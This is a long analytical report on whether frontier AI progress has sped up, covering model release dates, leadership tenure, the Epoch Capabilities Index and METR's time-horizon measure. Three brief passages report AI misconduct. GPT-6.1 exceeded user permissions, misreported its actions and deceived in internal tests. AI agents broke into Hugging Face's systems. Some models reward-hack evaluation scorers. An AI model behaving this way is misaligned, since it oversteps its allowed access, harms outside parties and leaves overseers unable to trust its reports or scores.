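The list below gives the release dates of the main general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since GPT-4. It leaves out mini versions, slower "Pro" versions and coding models, and it includes a mid-sized model only if no larger one with the same version number was already on sale. The numbers in brackets are days since the same company's previous entry.

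| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, 14 March; GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November (237) | Claude 1, 14 March; Claude 2, 11 July (119); Claude 2.1, 21 November (133) | PaLM 2, 10 May; Gemini 1.0, 6 December (210) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May (189); o1, 12 September (122) | Claude 3, 4 March (104); Sonnet 3.5, 20 June (108); Sonnet 3.6, 22 October (124) | Gemini 1.5, 15 February (71); Gemini 2.0, 11 December (300) |
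| 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February (168); o3, 16 April (48); GPT-5, 7 August (113); GPT-5.1, 13 November (98); GPT-5.2, 11 December (28) | Sonnet 3.7, 24 February (125); Claude 4, 22 May (87); Opus 4.1, 5 August (75); Sonnet 4.5, 29 September (55); Opus 4.5, 24 November (56) | Gemini 2.5, 25 March (104); Gemini 3, 18 November (238) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March (84); GPT-5.5, 23 April (49); GPT-5.6, about 9 July (77); GPT-6, 3 September (56); GPT-6.2, November | Opus 4.6, 5 February (73); Opus 4.7, 16 April (70); Opus 4.8, 28 May (42); Fable 5, 9 June (12); Opus 5, July; Opus 5.5, 22 September; Fable 5.2, 9 November | Gemini 3.1, 19 February (93); Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May (89); Gemini 4, by early December |

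Most of the release dates from 2024 to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's database. Epoch's November newsletters give the release date of Fable 5.2 and show that GPT-6.2 was out by November 17. Gemini 4 appears in test results that the security startup Gray Swan published in early December.

Together, the three companies released seven such models in 2023, seven in 2024, 12 in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026. OpenAI released two a year in 2023 and 2024, five in 2025 and at least five in 2026 by early December. Anthropic released three a year in 2023 and 2024, five in 2025 and at least seven in 2026. Google released two a year from 2023 to 2025 and at least three in 2026. On this count, most of the speed-up came in 2025, and it continued in 2026 mainly at Anthropic.

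Whole generations follow a different pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now each release roughly one a year, but only OpenAI sped up to reach that pace. It took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic took 119 days from Claude 1 to Claude 2, then 237, 444 and 383 days for the next three generations. Google took 371 days from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.0, 342 to Gemini 3, and at most 382 to Gemini 4.

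Even OpenAI's speed-up depends on how it numbered its models. In September 2024 the company released its first reasoning model as o1. If it had called that model GPT-5, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been 548 days instead of 877.

New version numbers used to mark rare, large improvements. GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after OpenAI published GPT-3. Now a company can release an improvement as soon as it has one and raise the version number by 0.1. Some of these updates barely change scores on general tests. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference far too small to mean anything. Tunguz found that gains of three or more points on Artificial Analysis' index came about every three and a half months, with smaller gains in between.

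### Variants, sizes and previews

A count can also include the same model several times. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 59, 55 and 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. Epoch AI's database has four entries for GPT-5.4: the standard and Pro versions from 5 March 2026, and the mini and nano versions from 17 March. Depending on how strictly releases are counted, these are either one release or four in 12 days.

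Trackers that include any new model inflate the numbers even more. LLM Reference's *The LLM market, this week* (2026) listed 15 new models for the week of 2 November, but four were different sizes of one translation program, PLaMo 3 Translate, and two were versions of OpenAI's image generator. None of these six could advance the frontier of general capability.

Specialized versions are harder to classify. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February 2026, scored 155.9 on Epoch AI's index, two points above the general-purpose GPT-5.2. Counting it splits OpenAI's 84-day gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 into gaps of 56 and 28 days.

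Counting models by name can cause the opposite error, because it misses updates released under an old name. Epoch AI lists versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025, in addition to the May 2024 original. In October 2024 Anthropic released a better Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and users began calling it 3.6. If companies now give new numbers to improvements they would once have released under the old name, the count rises even though customers don't get new models any more often.

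Some models have no single release date. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, the full model on 5 December and a version for software developers on 17 December. It announced o3 on 20 December but released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a similar case, in which partner organizations had already been using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws when Anthropic announced its abilities in April 2026, before any public release. The choice of date can change the measured interval between models by months, so a fair comparison has to use the same kind of date for every model.

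### How long a model stays the best

A stricter measure is how long each record-holding model keeps its lead. It excludes variants that fall short of the frontier and models from companies that are still catching up.

Journalists and investors often cite a finding that leading models now stay on top for only about seven weeks, which comes from an analysis Epoch AI published in July 2026. For each model that had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, Epoch counted the days until another model beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Another 17 models had led by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these later leads was o1's, at 98 days. The six longest leads overall, including GPT-4's, all began by August 2025.

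Epoch AI's end date for GPT-4's lead matches the date in Claude 3 Opus's version label. Anthropic announced the model on 4 March, and using that date would make the lead four days longer. People using the models noticed the change at the time. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, wrote on 8 March that GPT-4 had been the best model for more than a year, and that four companies had then released models that came near it or beat it within four weeks.

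The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible reasons why GPT-4 held the lead longer than later models. GPT-4 may have been an outlier, so far ahead that rivals needed a year to match it. Or competition may have become fiercer since, so that the lead changes more often and in smaller steps. Both are probably true, and both could be true even if developers haven't sped up.

Tenure has the same weakness as the pooled gap, because it shortens when more labs compete, even if none of them speeds up. Suppose only one lab makes frontier models, improves them at a steady rate and releases one every 180 days. Each model leads for 180 days. If a second, equally good lab starts releasing models on the same schedule but 90 days out of step, each model leads for only 90 days and beats the previous leader by half as much. With five such labs, evenly spaced, each model leads for 36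 days. In all three cases, the best model improves by about the same amount in a year.

By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, but at least five of those changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counted only 12 occasions since GPT-4 on which the record passed from one lab to another. GPT-5, for example, led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a version of the same model that spends longer on each answer.

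GPT-5 Pro led by half a point, 150.5 to 150.0, though the uncertainty on each score is several points. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. Chance can also keep a model in the lead. GPT-5.5 Pro still led in June 2026, with 161.3 to Claude Fable 5's 161.0. The scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds new tests, so the list of past leaders could change.

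A different index, from Keenable, shows a more uneven trend. Keenable found 27 models that had taken an outright benchmark lead, and averaged the five most recent gaps between them. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. A single long gap can strongly affect a five-gap average. One as long as GPT-4's would contribute 70 days until it dropped out of the calculation. But this effect cannot explain the rise in 2026, when new leaders took longer to appear than they had a few months earlier.

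### A release date is a decision

All these measures use a model's release date, but its abilities exist earlier, sometimes by months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6, mentions that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If companies wait less time before releasing a finished model, customers get models sooner even though the underlying technology has not sped up.

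Competition gives AI companies a reason to release models sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 28 days after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After Google's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" inside the company. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model was ready anyway, and the release dates fit either account.

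A shortage of chips can delay a model's release, because serving millions of customers takes a lot of computing power. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Only subscribers to its most expensive plan got the model at first.

Safety testing caused a longer delay in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level on the company's scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It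 held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a major one only on 28 August.

Anthropic did not slow down at the same time. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two labs' different approaches could put them on different release schedules. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but by then its releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Most customers still had to wait, because OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of organizations.

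GPT-6 came out about 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Nobody could tell from that gap that GPT-6 had been delayed without knowing when OpenAI could have released it.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 launched, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. The company confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

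The problem was the model's behaviour rather than its ability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy. But she said it did not reliably stay within the tasks and permissions users had given it, and fell short in how it reported its work to them. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds, citing the *Journal*, that internal tests had found more deception than in the previous model. In some cases GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose its actions.

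OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, between 59 and 75 days after GPT-6. If GPT-6.1 had passed its tests and come out in October, the average gap between these releases would have been four to five weeks, and OpenAI would have appeared to be releasing models twice as fast.

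## Have capabilities improved faster, or have releases only become more frequent?

More frequent releases mean faster progress only if each new model still improves on the last by about as much as before. The pace of progress is the product of two quantities:

progress per year = average gain per release × releases per year

A company gains 15 points a year on some scale whether it releases three models, each five points better than the last, or 15 models, each one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires a scale that works for models released years apart.

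### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't serve as that scale, because it covers too narrow a range of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Neither test would show which model in each pair was better. Ho and colleagues therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

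They describe each model by one number, its ability, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty and its slope. An S-shaped logistic curve links these numbers to the score they expect the model to get:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of different ability. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a slope of 2, a model needs to be only one unit above the difficulty to score 88%.

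This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model C scores 50% on a hard one. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, B is two units above A and C is one unit above B, so C is three units above A.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts all of them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time must come from the scores.

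The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability at 1.81 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For the public version, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). One original unit is therefore worth about 24 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4, at 126, and GPT-5.

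A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting on average for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions show that some models specialize. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Lee gives a later example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and scored 170 on a version based only on mathematics. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

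### Both the gains and the frequency rose

In September 2026, Epoch AI published the scores behind two trends, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Each trend includes only models that outscored every earlier model of their type. The formula first divides the total gain in each trend by the number of record-setting models after the first.

| | Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | Ratio |
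|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per new record | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 1.7 |
| New records per year | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Gain per year | 5.8 points | 14.9 points | 2.5 |

New records came about one and a half times as often among reasoning models, and the average gain per record was about 1.7 times as large. If labs had only released the same progress in smaller steps, the average gain would have fallen. More frequent records therefore account for less than half of the increase in pace, at least on this scale.

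The averages are more reliable than the individual steps. Some steps, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead over GPT-5, are well within the margin of error.

Counting the releases that set no record gives a different answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released seven main models in 2024 and 12 in 2025, not counting variants such as GPT-5 Pro. The best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, so the gain per release fell from 2.4 points to 1.0. By this measure, the three companies released many more models in 2025, but the frontier advanced more slowly.

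But the full version of o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and raised the best score by six points. If OpenAI had released it in January, the gains would have been 10.4 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025, and progress would have seemed to speed up instead. A single release date can reverse the comparison, so researchers fit trends to several years of data rather than comparing calendar years.

### The break in 2024

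Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The date that fitted best was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained about 8.3 points a year before then and about 15.5 a year afterwards. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about a year and a half at the later one.

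When the analysis was repeated on 2,000 random resamples of the records, two lines did better than a single line in about 90% of them on one standard criterion and 80% on another. Both criteria penalize the extra flexibility of a second line. The size and timing of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

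Ho and colleagues had also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This agreement adds little evidence of an acceleration, because both analyses used essentially the same index. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that contained none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that need further evidence.

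The April date is odd if reasoning models caused the change, because OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis avoids this problem by fitting a separate line to each type of model. The frontier for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was almost five points above the other one, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Two lines that have to meet can't represent such a jump, and their closest fit bends upwards before it happens, which probably explains why the fitted break came early.

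### Which curve predicts best?

The earlier analysis compared a straight line with a bent one, but didn't test whether progress had accelerated smoothly. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning programs for unusual tasks.

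In the formulas below, y is the capability score, t is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are numbers that the researchers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes once or not at all |
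| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less and less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

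A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, because it can bend to follow chance variation. The researchers therefore judged the curves by their predictions, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. They then added the remaining data one point at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions at each step. Their main measure was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cut-off. They chose this period in advance because it was long enough to make forecasting a real challenge but short enough for the limited history of the data.

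They also prepared the data in four ways, to check that the pattern of releases did not affect the result:

- **State of the art on release:** only models that beat every earlier one.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record.
- **Daily interpolated:** a value for each day on a straight line from one record to the next.

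The interpolated version most directly addresses the worry that frequent releases look like progress. Suppose the best score rises from 140 to 150 over a year. In the first method, five evenly spaced releases that add two points each would produce five data points, while a single ten-point release at the end of the year would produce one, so a period with more releases would have more influence on the fitted curve. With daily interpolation, both histories become the same straight line from 140 to 150, with one value per day.

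All four methods led to the same main conclusions. Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

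Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The researchers tested the ranking by dropping single data points, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. They concluded that they could not determine an exact growth rate, so it remains unclear whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating.

The cause is also hard to isolate because the term "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made over the same few months. They began to use more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for each answer and trained them to produce long chains of reasoning.

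WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, unlike in the tasks that developers have recently emphasized in reinforcement learning. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily fail to show up.

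The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where labs have tried to improve their models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A high score on the ECI doesn't guarantee success at such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, not even the two models in the title, which were then at the top of the ECI.

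### The scores of late 2026

Epoch AI fitted its September trend line only to reasoning models released up to June 2026, so it can be used to check later models. Extended to GPT-6 Astra's launch on 3 September, the line gives 165.3. The model scored 166, almost exactly on trend.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and set a record of 174, which Epoch AI described as higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The extended trend line gives about 168 for that date and does not reach 174 until April 2027, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the upper edge of the 90% range for a new record-setter.

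One score at the edge of the range is weak evidence of a second acceleration. Refitting the index may also have widened the gap. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison, but by 23 October Epoch AI listed it at 166. If all scores at the top of the index rose by two points after September, correcting for that would put Fable 5.2 only about four points above the old trend line, well within the expected range.

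The public scores also leave out models that labs have not released. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that one such model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

Every comparison of slopes assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, this is true of the ECI: going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, so a steeper slope should mean faster progress. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units, so a change in slope may come from the scale instead of the models.

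Temperature in Celsius has equal units, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40. This isn't true of exam marks. If Alice gets three out of ten in mathematics, Ben four and Carla six, Carla is probably the best mathematician of the three, but the difference in ability between her and Ben isn't necessarily twice that between Ben and Alice.

The same problem affects the yearly gains on the index. Suppose the best models in four successive years score 124, 130, 144 and 158. Progress seems to jump from 6 points a year to 14. On another scale, the same models might score 124, 134, 144 and 154, a steady gain of 10 points a year. Both scales put the models in the same order, so their ranking can't show which scale has the right spacing.

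In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the spacing. When the slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well but would give different spacing. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad picture would remain much the same. Even replacing every score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97.

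Ranks would still be a poor measure of speed. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a much better model ready and its competitors have given up. If Anthropic releases the model in one step, the top rank rises by one. If it reaches the same model through 100 small upgrades over the same period, the top rank rises by 100. Daily interpolation keeps frequent releases from distorting a trend this way, but it doesn't make equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability.

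Lewis's more serious concern is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to separate the current frontier models, and developers then work to improve their scores on them. The index can distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that the curve relating capability to score has the same basic shape for every benchmark, varying only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

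New benchmarks could account for some or all of the 2024 break in the ECI. Many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The new tests may have shifted what the index measures towards the skills reasoning models were best at. METR's time horizon might have a similar flaw, and if so, its agreement with the ECI would not independently confirm the break.

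Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML V2 fits the explanation, because it is a single test with a fairly shallow slope and showed no acceleration. But its result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for that kind of task, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the gaps between models' scores but not their order, so claims about which model is ahead still hold as long as the benchmarks are a fair guide. In December 2024, for example, o1 scored 142.7, ahead of the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2.

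Time lags are also unaffected by the size of the gaps between scores, because they depend only on the order of the scores and on the calendar. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on 16 July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that level, on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. In October Epoch AI used the same kind of measure for cybersecurity and found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was about level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

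OpenAI covered one part of the scale faster than Google did. It took 329 days to get from its first model above 130 to its first model at 150 or more, while Google took 420 days. OpenAI would still be faster on any scale that kept the models in the same order.

The frontier as a whole, however, passes through each part of the scale only once. Comparing its speed in 2025 with its speed in 2023 therefore means comparing different parts of the scale, which is valid only if a point represents the same improvement in each. The September comparison has this weakness because its two trends barely overlap. The record-setting non-reasoning models scored between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models between 137 and 162.

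Looking at each company's trend separately helps to some extent. If the scale were stretched above a certain score, every company's trend should bend at that score, whenever the company reached it. But the two bends that nostalgebraist described came at different scores, so one stretched section of the scale can't explain both. OpenAI's best models scored in the 130s when its progress sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's scored close to 150 when its progress sped up in late 2025. A shift in the benchmarks towards coding and mathematics might explain both bends, if each company's scores began to rise faster when it started training heavily for those skills. In that case the models did start to improve faster, though perhaps only at the kinds of work the newer benchmarks test.

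## How quickly is the length of task that AI can do growing?

METR's latest estimate is that the length of task frontier models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months. Its estimate for 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, which accounts for part of the difference. Both estimates apply mainly to software work that a computer can check.

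METR's chart is among the most influential in the debate about AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test behind it the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 were single steps in a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning tasks that take a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each.

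| Time for a skilled person | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of typed commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

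METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

METR then runs each model on the same tasks, now six times per task, and a program scores the results. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

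log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how much its chances of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero, 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model solves 77% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of tasks that take four hours. Its log-odds of success are about 1.2 on the short tasks and −1.2 on the long ones. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling. They reach zero, a 50% chance of success, at one hour, which is the model's time horizon. On the same curve, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and that both grew at a similar pace.

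To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. For example, three models released a year apart might have horizons of 8, 32 and 256 minutes. The base-2 logarithms are 3, 5 and 8. The best straight line through them rises by 2.5 a year, so the horizon doubles every 12 / 2.5, or 4.8, months. But the horizon took six months to double in the first year and four in the second, so dropping the oldest model would shorten the estimated doubling time to four months.

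The method estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian make this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis that criticizes other parts of the method.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

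### Newer models and newer tasks

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR estimated the seven-month doubling time from models released since 2019, starting with GPT-2. Growth already looked faster among the newest models, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024.

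In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for both sets:

| Models included | 170 old tasks | 228 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

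On the old tasks, the horizon doubled about 1.8 times as fast among models since 2024 as over the whole period. Switching to the new tasks sped up doubling among the recent models by a further factor of 1.2, so most of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 89 was already visible on the old tasks. The switch hardly changed the doubling time for the whole period, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

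The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. The estimate fell by 35% for the original GPT-4, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and by 57% for its November 2023 update. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The old estimates imply that task length doubled every 188 days over the 877 days between the releases of the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the new ones imply that it doubled every 148 days.

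METR also changed the software it runs the tests on, but found that this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. GPT-4's estimates probably moved so much partly because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. If a four-minute task is hardly easier than an eight-minute one, a small change in a model's success rate can halve or double its horizon.

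By May 2026 the new tasks were also becoming too easy for the models. Locating the 50% point requires both tasks that a model usually solves and tasks it usually fails, and METR had too few that the models usually failed. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one machine learning test and information from Anthropic.

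Kinniment and colleagues then published new results in November 2026, using much longer tasks. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 110 days (3.6 months). That is between the two January estimates, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because of this, and because the tasks had changed again, the November figure doesn't show whether growth sped up again or slowed down during 2026.

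The horizons allow a rough check of METR's figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour on the January tasks. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. Even if the 27-hour model came out just before METR published, the increase took less than 21 months, or at most 4.4 months per doubling. That is a little slower than METR's figure, but the two horizons come from different tasks, and a trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two.

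### How reliable the estimates are

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks use an expert's estimate because METR lacked enough valid human attempts.

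An error that affects every task equally wouldn't change the doubling time. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested errors that vary between tasks by carrying the uncertainty in each human time through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

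The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

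The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If task length doubles every 131 days, it takes about nine months to grow from the lower limit to the upper one. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, which probably explains why later tables list the same model at 293 minutes.

The trend is more certain because it draws on many models. For models since 2023, the interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Even 161 days is shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

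Cheating can inflate a model's horizon. Some models exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with keyword searches, AI reviewers and manual checks, and several people examine each suspicious run before deciding whether to change its score. It also revised or removed some easily exploited tasks in January. Any cheating it missed would still count as success, and if cheating by newer models were harder to detect, the trend would look too steep.

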